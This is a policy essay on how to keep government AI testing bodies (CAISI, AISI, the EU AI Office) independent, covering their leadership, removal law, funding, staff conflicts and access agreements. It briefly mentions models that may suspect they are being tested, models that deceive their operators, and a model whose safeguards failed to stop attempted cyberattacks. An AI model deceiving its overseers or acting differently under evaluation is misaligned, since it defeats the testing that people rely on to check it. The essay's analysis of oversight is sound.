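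One reason Liu rejects CAISI as the assessor is that it may be too small to complete enough evaluations, each within 30 days. But by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 in about two and a half years, roughly the pace at which the centres would start, though some may have been lighter than the NSA's tests would be. Liu's other reason is that the administration wants to keep authority with the security agencies. That is a realistic account of what the administration wants, but it doesn't show that those agencies would do the best testing.

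Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after public consultation, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million. A partner would need a real role in critical infrastructure, adequate security, and logs of how it used the model. It could not be chosen on the basis of a commercial relationship with the developer. Published criteria would do more than the research centres to expose favouritism, because a rejected company could check its own case against them.

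A few additions would make the centres a stronger check on the NSA's director. A different official, such as the director of NIST with classified advice from the NSA, could set the threshold and keep it fixed while a model was being tested. The NSA's director could be required to explain in writing any departure from a centre's result. The centre could then send its report and that explanation to the Defense Department and, at the same time, to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified documents. None of this would reveal test questions to developers or foreign governments.

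## Appointing and removing the people in charge

A politician who dislikes a review body's findings may find it easier to replace its head than to alter the report. The new head can cancel the next test or delay the next publication without changing any scores. The body's designers therefore have to decide who appoints the head, what experience the head needs, how long the term lasts, who can end it early and for what reasons, and who takes over when the post is vacant. No statute settles any of this for CAISI, and its leadership changed repeatedly between April and July 2026.

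### CAISI's changes of leadership

The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, the White House removed him in April, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

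The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. No law prevented the department from changing its mind about a candidate, as this account describes, or the White House from overruling the department on who should run its testing centre, as the other account describes.

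Burns's previous job at Anthropic could have been a legitimate concern, since a tester may go easy on a former employer. But a rule against such conflicts would have to cover every developer, including OpenAI, where Burns had also worked. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". If officials objected only to Anthropic, they were applying a political test rather than protecting the centre from capture.

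His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He came to CAISI from a job advising the deputy secretary of commerce. Fall had no obvious ties to a frontier developer, but he was already close to the politicians who would receive his findings.

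Fall left after about three months. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July and that two unnamed sources also described it as a resignation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's spokesman gave no indication of this in April, when he announced Fall as "the next Director". CyberScoop reported that the department did not explain the circumstances of the departure.

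Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, suggested that the White House had forced Fall out. In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he first wrote that Fall had "resigned" and later asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors. He attributed the second claim to public reporting, but the Transformer article he cited describes only Burns's removal and refers to Fall as the centre's current leader. Resignation is the better-supported account, although officials can press someone to resign, as they reportedly did with Burns.

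Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. He was a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had started at NIST three weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by 8 November, according to AP.

A long vacancy makes a review body easier to influence. An acting head who wants the permanent job has to please whoever makes the appointment, and one who doesn't want it, such as someone already running a large standards agency, may have little time for the role. Still, testing continued in July, the month Fall left, when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

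### How AISI and the AI Office choose their heads

AISI's director is a civil servant. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, British departments must normally recruit civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. That makes it harder for a minister to install an ally, but the rules allow exceptions for short-term posts, and a former GCHQ official took over AISI as interim director in September 2025. Ministers don't usually dismiss officials themselves, but they can redefine the director's job or reorganise the institute.

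The European Commission appoints the head of the AI Office, as it does its other directors. In November 2026 it named three directors in other departments, all of whom already worked for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU names three new directors in justice, research, and secretariat shake-up*. Insiders know how to get a decision through the Commission, but they depend on it for their next promotion. The EU's staff rules protect a senior official's career better than their hold on a particular post. The Commission can transfer the official in the interest of the service, and the official can challenge the move in the EU courts.

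The European Data Protection Supervisor, the AI Act's more independent enforcer, is much harder to dismiss. The European Parliament and the member states appoint the supervisor for five years, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. The EU could give the head of a testing body the same protection.

| Body | Who chooses the head | Fixed term | Who can move or remove the head |
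|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The host department, under civil service rules | None | The host department |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department, though the White House has intervened | None | The Commerce Department or the White House |
| AI Office | The European Commission | None | The European Commission |
| NRC (five commissioners) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Five years | The president; the legal limits on removal are now in doubt |

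### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has usually protected US regulators with for-cause removal rules, like the NRC's, which let the president dismiss them only for specified failings. In June 2026 the Supreme Court took away most of that protection.

The Supreme Court's rulings had conflicted for a century on whether Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that President Woodrow Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection, without giving a reason that the law allowed. The justices reasoned that a postmaster did executive work, but that the FTC's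 work was "predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members did not have to answer to the president.

Later justices found that distinction hard to defend. By 1988 the Court had acknowledged that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the protection to new kinds of agency.

In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and a district judge reinstated her, but the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while it considered the case. Her legal protection therefore did not keep her in office even before the Court changed the law.

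In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for cause, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it for him. He reasoned that voters then know whom to blame when officials use that power badly.

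Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the decision unsettled a practice dating back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. She also objected that the majority did not say what would happen to lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar removal rules at dozens of other commissions as being on "precarious legal footing".

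On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. It upheld the governors' protection from removal because of what it called the central bank's distinct historical tradition, which an AI commission would not have. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls the ruling narrow and notes that the Court faulted the administration for not letting the Fed official argue her case.

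### What a protected AI commission could still do

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court considers an agency to be using executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, judges cases internally or sues on behalf of the United States. If an AI commission did any of these things, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. This would almost certainly have applied to the licensing body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.

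A commission that only tested models and reported on them would have a better chance. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it pointed to an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. Relying on that passage would be risky, because the justices' examples of bodies Congress had chartered without giving them executive power included the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, which have little in common with a government laboratory.

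The law also makes it hard to protect a commission from both developers and the president. If a commission could fine a developer for withholding a model, it would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, but courts would be more likely to treat it as executive and let the president dismiss its members. Congress could try to avoid this by giving a department under the president the power to demand models, and having a separate commission, with members protected from dismissal, test them and publish the results. The president could still stop the department from demanding a model, but he would find it harder to influence the commission's conclusions about a model it had received.

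Congress could protect a technical director, rather than commissioners, from removal. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had recognised an exception for "inferior officers" (officials who work under someone the president has appointed) if they had limited duties and no power over policy. A director who ran tests under the commerce secretary would fit that description better than a commissioner who granted licences. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may have called this exception into question too.

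A bill should still work if a court strikes out its removal clause, however it is designed. In earlier cases the Supreme Court removed only the invalid clause and left the agency and its powers in place. If members of Congress agreed to create a powerful AI commission because it would be independent, they could therefore end up with an equally powerful one under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress would find it hard to take the powers back, because a president would probably veto the bill and Congress would need a supermajority to override the veto.

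### How long staggered terms delay a president

Suppose a commission has five members with five-year terms, and one term ends on 30 June each year. A new president takes office on 20 January. If he can remove members only for cause, the seats open as follows:

| Date | Months in office | Seats he has been able to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June, first year | 5 | 1 |
| 30 June, second year | 17 | 2 |
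| 30 June, third year | 29 | 3, a majority |
| 30 June, fourth year | 41 | 4 |

A president who can't remove members at will needs almost two and a half years to appoint a majority of the five members, assuming that nobody resigns and the Senate confirms his nominees at once. If he can remove members at will, he can open all five seats on his first day and has to wait only for the Senate to confirm three people.

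A president may not need to appoint anyone new to gain control of a commission. When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He chose a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March he dismissed the other two Democrats, Slaughter and Bedoya, which left only the two Republicans and gave him control in about two months without a Senate vote.

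Even with for-cause protection, a one-term president can fill four of the five seats before he leaves, so five-year terms only delay his control. Seven-year terms, which the FTC has, delay it for longer. With five members whose terms end in different years, two of every seven years have no vacancy. If those two years came at the start of a presidency, the president would not fill a third seat until his fifth year, after a single term has ended. Voters who wanted a stricter or more lenient commission would also have to wait longer.

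### The NRC since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the usual model for an AI commission, is the best test of these rules. It had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office in January 2025. Republicans held the next two terms to end, in June 2025 and June 2026, so the Democrats could have kept their majority until June 2027.

On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term on the NRC ran until 2029, leaving the commission evenly divided between the parties. The decision in *Slaughter* was still a year away, and *Humphrey's Executor* was binding precedent. Hanson objected that his dismissal was without cause and contrary to law. Because the NRC licenses reactors and enforces its own rules, its remaining members would now find it very hard to defend in court their protection against dismissal without cause.

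Trump had already tightened his control over the commission in other ways. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 requires independent agencies to send important rules to the White House for review before publishing them. It also lets the White House budget director adjust how they spend their money, and makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on the agencies' staff. The order applied to commissioners whom Trump had not dismissed and perhaps did not want to dismiss.

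This kind of review applies to rules, not test reports, so it would not automatically delay an AI commission's findings. But if the commission set its danger thresholds by rule, the White House would see them first and could ask for changes. A statute could avoid that by having the commission publish thresholds as technical guidance, though developers would then have no duty to follow them.

Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further into technical matters. In it, Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer proportionally. Scientists do disagree about that model at low doses, and a president may reasonably ask a slow regulator to hurry. But the order shows that a president can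 press a technical agency on the assumptions behind its safety judgements as well as on its priorities. With an AI commission, a president could set a deadline too short for the slower tests, or ask it to reconsider how much help a model must give an attacker before it counts as dangerous.

### Protections that survive removal at will

Even if a president can dismiss the head of a review body at any time, the law can make doing so less useful.

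One way is to restrict who can take over. A statute could require the head to have experience in evaluating AI systems and to have had no financial interest in a developer for, say, two years. The president could still dismiss an uncooperative head but would have to choose a replacement who met the same requirements. American courts have accepted reasonable qualifications for office as long as they leave the president a real choice. However, a strict rule would leave fewer candidates, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. A two-year ban might have excluded Burns. A better rule would let former employees of developers serve if they sold their shares and stayed out of tests of their former employer's models, although a head who had to stay out of every Anthropic test would miss a large part of the work.

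Qualification rules are of little use if an acting head doesn't have to meet them. A statute could automatically make the body's most senior career scientist the acting head and set a deadline for the president to nominate a permanent head.

Senate confirmation would make a nominee's ties public, but it could also lengthen vacancies. CISA, the cyber defence agency, has had no confirmed director since January 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Taps Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio to Lead CISA* (2026). Trump's first nominee withdrew after waiting more than a year. When Trump nominated an executive of the software company Palantir in November 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan questioned his independence because of the company's work for the government. A reviewer of AI models needs that sort of scrutiny, but nearly two years without a confirmed head is a serious drawback.

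Congress can also require the president to give it notice and reasons before a dismissal. It has such a rule for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president must give Congress his reasons 30 days in advance, which gives legislators time to object and the inspector time to finish urgent work. But Trump ignored the rule in January 2025, when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, held that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. A notice rule would work better for a testing body if the law also required the body to send Congress all its completed findings as soon as the president gave notice. A president who disliked a report would then risk publicising it by dismissing the person in charge.

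The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority before a commission acts. These rules restrain a regulator whose majority wants to do something drastic, but in a testing body they could help a president suppress a finding. He could dismiss enough members to break the quorum, and the commission could not publish anything. The statute should therefore make publication automatic and require a supermajority to withhold a report. The supermajority should be calculated from all five seats, including vacant ones. If withholding took four votes and the president had dismissed two members, the remaining three could not withhold a report even if they all wanted to.

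Career scientists may be the most practical protection. Agencies can generally dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance, and the scientists can appeal. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration. The staff had kept the work going through changes of director. But they could not make the White House listen, and they could not publish their reports once the administration had stopped publication.

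Their own protection may also have weakened. The civil service rules rest largely on nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions, and the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may affect those decisions. A statute could add some protection that doesn't depend on tenure. For instance, it could require the scientists who ran a test to sign the results, and require any superior who changed the text to record the change and the reason. A president could still dismiss the superior and reassign the scientists, but the original results would remain on file for Congress or an inspector general to find.

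## Paying and staffing the reviewer

Even where the law protects a review body's scientists from dismissal, a government that dislikes their findings can keep the body's budget flat while the number of models to test grows. This attracts less attention than dismissing a director. A developer can gain influence over a review by paying for it, supplying free computing, or employing the few people who know how to do it.

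### Budgets and headcounts

| Body | Money per year | Staff | Planned increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About £66 million ($89 million) | More than 100 technical staff | Another £120 million, period not stated |
| CAISI | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan | Less than a third of AISI's | $16 million and 34 positions, requested for 2027 |
| AI Office | No separate budget | 71 in the two units that do most of the enforcement | About 40 posts in 2027 |

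DSIT (2026) gave the British staff figure in its last annual report, which also said that more than 30 models had been tested. The budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that also says AISI received £240 million in 2025. The extra £120 million is reported in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury spread £23 million for another institute over three years but gave no period for AISI's money. The extra money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

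CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ reported that legislators had set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST put the centre's existing funding at $11 million and asked for a total of $27 million. Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, which seems to include an inflation adjustment of almost $1 million for all of NIST's AI work.

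Press comparisons of the two bodies' budgets differ, mainly over the American figure. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer put it at about $15 million, a little more than one-sixth. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which usually pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan dates from July 2024, when GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced $13.8 million from the fund for two departments. MeriTalk reported that $10 million of it was for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

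AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's ratio, and 8.9 times $10 million. The Associated Press did not show its arithmetic, but £240 million over four years would be about $80 million a year, or eight times $10 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what CAISI can rely on, because the loan runs out.

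AISI spends less than about £660,000 a year on each technical employee, since the budget behind that figure also pays for computing and other staff. If it has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff, it spends somewhat less than twice as much per person. NIST's $16 million request works out at about $470,000 for each new position, but only about a third of the money would pay for salaries and benefits. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services and equipment, so a legislature that funds only salaries will limit how many tests the staff can run.

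The AI Office staff figures come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that number without explaining how Pour Demain derived it, so it is weak evidence of how many people the Office needs. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 111 people, some of whom work on rules for other kinds of AI. The new posts are contract positions, which at the Commission often last only a few years. Many of these reviewers will then need new jobs, and AI developers will be among the employers hiring.

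### Money that politicians control

CAISI depends on yearly appropriations. Before Congress sees a funding request, NIST must align it with the priorities of the commerce secretary and then the White House. This gives politicians who dislike the centre's findings two chances to shrink its budget in private.

The process is also slow. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal described Congress's work on the 2027 budget and NIST's next steps for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has called 12 months "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. By his measure, NIST has to guess testing costs about four generations of models ahead.

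A body that must ask for money every year also learns to describe its work in terms its government likes. NIST justified the 2027 request as a way to speed up the "global adoption of American AI". It asked for $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Such language doesn't change test results, but it gives officials a reason to ask why they funded a report that could hurt an American developer's sales.

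NIST did give Congress a target it could check, promising eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029. Legislators could use the target to ask why CAISI's reports stopped in June, but CAISI could meet it by publishing reports only on Chinese models. A better target would include the total number of completed evaluations and how many of them the public could read.

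AISI's £240 million appears to cover several years, which gives ministers fewer chances to punish it. The institute can also sign longer contracts for computing and offer specialists some certainty. But the money came from ministers, who can move it elsewhere or attach conditions to the next instalment. When the government disbanded DSIT, Tarassenko asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum. A five-year grant written into law, with a minimum amount, would protect the institute better than a large funding promise that the next government could withdraw.

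Industry has lobbied for more money for both bodies. OpenAI urged American policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. In Britain, the trade association techUK asked for more AISI funding before the budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". Developers get useful bug reports from good testers, and a favourable government finding can reassure their customers. They may also prefer a well-funded tester without legal powers to a regulator, so their support is not evidence that the tester is tough on them.

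### Fees: the nuclear example

A legislature can instead make developers pay for their own review. Since 1990, US law has required the nuclear regulator, the NRC, to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus more than $300 for each hour that NRC staff spend on their applications.

The payments are compulsory, and the annual fee is the same whether or not inspectors find a fault. A power company therefore can't punish the NRC by withholding payment. At the Davis-Besse reactor, NRC staff were trying to save the owner money, not to protect the agency's income.

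Hourly charges cause a different problem, because each additional question costs the applicant money. This gives companies a financial argument for shorter reviews, which they have taken to Congress. A law signed in 2019 limited the annual fee for reactors, and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate for applicants with advanced designs to less than half the normal rate. Both changes might be sensible, since high fees can stop a small company from applying, but they also show that an industry that pays for its regulator will expect a say in how much the regulator does.

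Fees from the companies it regulates haven't protected the NRC from politicians either, because Congress still decides how much it may spend. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee handling the agency's budget, threatened to cut that budget by a third unless the NRC became less adversarial towards the industry. He later described the threat in a book and credited it with changing the agency.

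The fees for an AI reviewer would be small. If five developers equally shared the $27 million that NIST requested for CAISI, each would pay about $5.4 million, roughly the annual fee for one reactor. But the NRC collects fees from more than 90 reactors, so it can manage without the fee from one. An AI reviewer funded by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one merged with a rival or stopped building frontier models. The government would therefore have to guarantee the budget and recover the fees afterwards.

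The formula for the fee also matters. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges large online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar cap for AI would exempt any developer that made a loss, however dangerous its models. In 2025, Meta and TikTok also got an EU court to annul the decisions setting their fees, because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A charge based on the computing power used for training, with the formula in the statute itself, would avoid both problems.

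AISI and CAISI couldn't impose such fees without new legislation. A voluntary fee would be worse than none, because a developer could stop paying after a harsh report.

### Free computing and borrowed expertise

Developers can also contribute in kind. According to the Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, on which the government is spending £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and does not review models, so the credits create no direct conflict. But if AISI came to depend on credits for its research, a developer could put pressure on it by reducing them, even if it still allowed every test.

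A developer can reasonably let testers use the model under review for free, because if it could charge them, it could set the price too high for thorough testing. A statute could require this free access and ban the reviewer from accepting credits for anything else.

CAISI has accepted another kind of help from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models. The two announced a joint research agreement in February 2025. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner. The first result, in 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually still answered questions they had identified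 as potentially dangerous.

Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and should make any policy decisions itself. He also said Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields, which is an attractive offer for an agency with $10 million a year.

But Scale is partly owned by a developer. In June 2025, four months after the agreement became public, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in the company for about $14 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board. OpenAI and Google, both Scale customers, then reportedly moved to end or reduce their business with it.

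Meta's stake in Scale matters because DualChem is useful only if its questions stay out of developers' training data. Fenkell stressed that Scale had kept the questions private, and nothing suggests that Meta has seen them. Meta's lack of votes limits its control over Scale, but a rival could still doubt a result that favours Meta. CAISI could reduce that doubt by writing some of the questions itself, not sharing them with Scale, and checking whether Meta's models did unusually well on Scale's questions.

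### Staff who come from developers

CAISI can't easily build its own staff of specialists. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the people it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. In its 2027 request, NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 a year for an AI research scientist, depending on grade.

Only a few companies build frontier models, and people who have worked at them know which safeguards tend to fail and how to get the most out of a model. Paul Christiano brought that knowledge to CAISI from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from the reviewers to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, months after her institute signed a testing agreement with it. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a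 job affected her work, but outsiders cannot check.

General rules for public servants cover some of these conflicts:

| Staff | Shares in a developer | Former employer | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's federal employees | It is a crime to work on a matter that affects their own finances, with an exemption for small holdings of publicly traded shares | They normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless an official authorises it | They may join a developer, but may never represent it to the government on a specific matter they worked on |
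| AISI's civil servants | They must declare relevant interests and follow the department's instructions | The department decides | They may need permission for one or two years after leaving |
| AI Office staff | They may not handle a matter if a personal or financial interest could impair their independence | The same rule applies | They must notify the Commission for two years after leaving, and it can forbid a job or set conditions |

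The American rule on shares is the strictest. Its exemption for small holdings doesn't cover shares in a private company, so a tester who still owned part of a privately held developer would have to sell, get a waiver or stay out of work involving that developer. But the rule applies to employees, and CAISI also offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A guest on another organisation's payroll may fall outside the rule, so any agreement with a guest should impose the same duties.

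The British rules depend more on managers' judgement. When Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, took charge in 2023 of the taskforce that became AISI, the government said he had agreed to measures to manage his conflicts of interest. Those measures may have been enough, but readers would know more if each AISI report listed who had stayed out of the work and why.

All three systems are weakest on future employment. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and none of the rules bans the move outright. Kratsios wants specialists to come to government for "tours of duty", which would help recruitment but would also leave many testers always close to their next job search. A legislature could bar testers, for a year after they leave, from joining a company whose model they had tested, and pay them for that year. Without pay, the ban would mostly discourage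 good candidates from applying.

### When Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than hiring from industry and let Boeing's employees do part of its work. Congress had long allowed the agency to delegate technical checks, and by the 2010s about 1,500 people at Boeing belonged to a unit that could approve designs on the FAA's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Individual representatives had previously reported directly to the FAA, but Boeing chose the members of this unit, and they reported to Boeing's managers.

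Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a fault in one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification, including work on MCAS, and its own engineers did not fully understand how powerful the software had become during development.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX described how information failed to reach the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this but did not report it. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling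 it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan.

The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international team of aviation regulators had found signs of such pressure in 2019. Boeing's design also relied on a single sensor and the FAA made its own mistakes, and neither inquiry showed that pressure alone caused the crashes.

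Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves individual members of the unit, who can speak directly to FAA staff, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also examine certain novel safety features itself before delegating work on them. Congress kept delegation partly because of the cost of ending it. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

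AI reviewers could come to rely on developers for the same reason. AISI already uses developers' internal results to calibrate its own tests, and a body with CAISI's budget would be tempted to accept a company's results instead of repeating the tests. It could limit the danger by rerunning a sample of the company's tests, chosen without notice, and by talking to the company's testers without their managers present. Private evaluators hired by developers need the same checks.

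The FAA approves the members of the unit at Boeing, but Boeing still pays them. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reformed system had made retaliation against them harder, but that managers could still punish them through their salaries and their place in line for furloughs.

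## Getting access by voluntary agreement

Government reviewers can't test an unreleased model until its developer gives them access. No law in Britain or the US requires developers to do that, so AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements. Developers have shared many of their strongest models under these agreements, but AISI lost access to several in September 2026.

### What an agreement settles

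An access agreement should specify which models the developer will share and whether testers also get versions without safeguards. It should also cover how deep the access goes, when it starts, who may see the results and how either side can leave.

Depth is the least familiar of these terms. With shallow access, testers send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. With deeper access, they can also read the model's intermediate reasoning, which may show that it suspected it was being tested, or train the model further to see what an attacker could make it do. The deepest access includes the developer's training data and methods. AISI doesn't have this level of access; in May 2026 the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

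In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Britain signed three memoranda in 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agreed to continue their research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative and lists what the partnership "may include". Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has a specific promise of access to models.

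| Term | US agreements, as NIST announced them | UK memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Major new models" (2024) | Google DeepMind's "frontier models"; none specified for Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Developers often supply versions with fewer or no safeguards; no stated duty | Not mentioned |
| Depth | Evaluation and joint research | "Priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's models; possible information-sharing with OpenAI |
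| Timing | Before and after release; no number of days | Not mentioned |
| Results | Feedback to developers; information for the government | No rule on who may read or publish a test result |
| Leaving | Not mentioned | Google DeepMind's lapses after 36 months; no notice period in any of the three |

The British memoranda are public in full. NIST's announcements only summarise the American agreements, so terms that seem to be missing may be in the unpublished texts. The British memoranda may not include every term either, because all three allow separate binding agreements. For example, a confidentiality contract between AISI and a developer could contain the rules on publication that the memoranda lack.

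"Priority technical access" could mean very little. Google DeepMind could honour it by giving AISI the version meant for customers two days before launch, as long as nobody else got it sooner. A stronger clause would guarantee testers a minimum number of working days, specify which versions they receive, and require the developer to tell them if it changed the model after they had started.

All three memoranda also cover business unrelated to testing. Google DeepMind's includes a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini built around England's national curriculum. The parties agreed that taking part would neither help nor hurt the company's bids for public contracts, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. But a minister who wanted the school product might still worry about how Google would react to a harsh report. On the other hand, a developer with several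 projects in Britain has more to lose by falling out with the government over one of them.

DSIT, which negotiated the memoranda, no longer exists. The memoranda aren't legally binding, so their effect depends only on how far the companies and the Cabinet Office choose to follow them.

### Renegotiating the American agreements

When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, NIST added that it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 AI strategy. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither statement specified which terms had changed.

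The commerce secretary's priorities are therefore now part of CAISI's agreements with the companies, as well as its internal instructions. In 2025 he directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". If the new agreements limit access to testing for those risks, a developer could refuse to let CAISI test whether its model deceives its operators, on the grounds that the agreement doesn't cover it. CAISI's scientists would then need the secretary's support before they could ask again.

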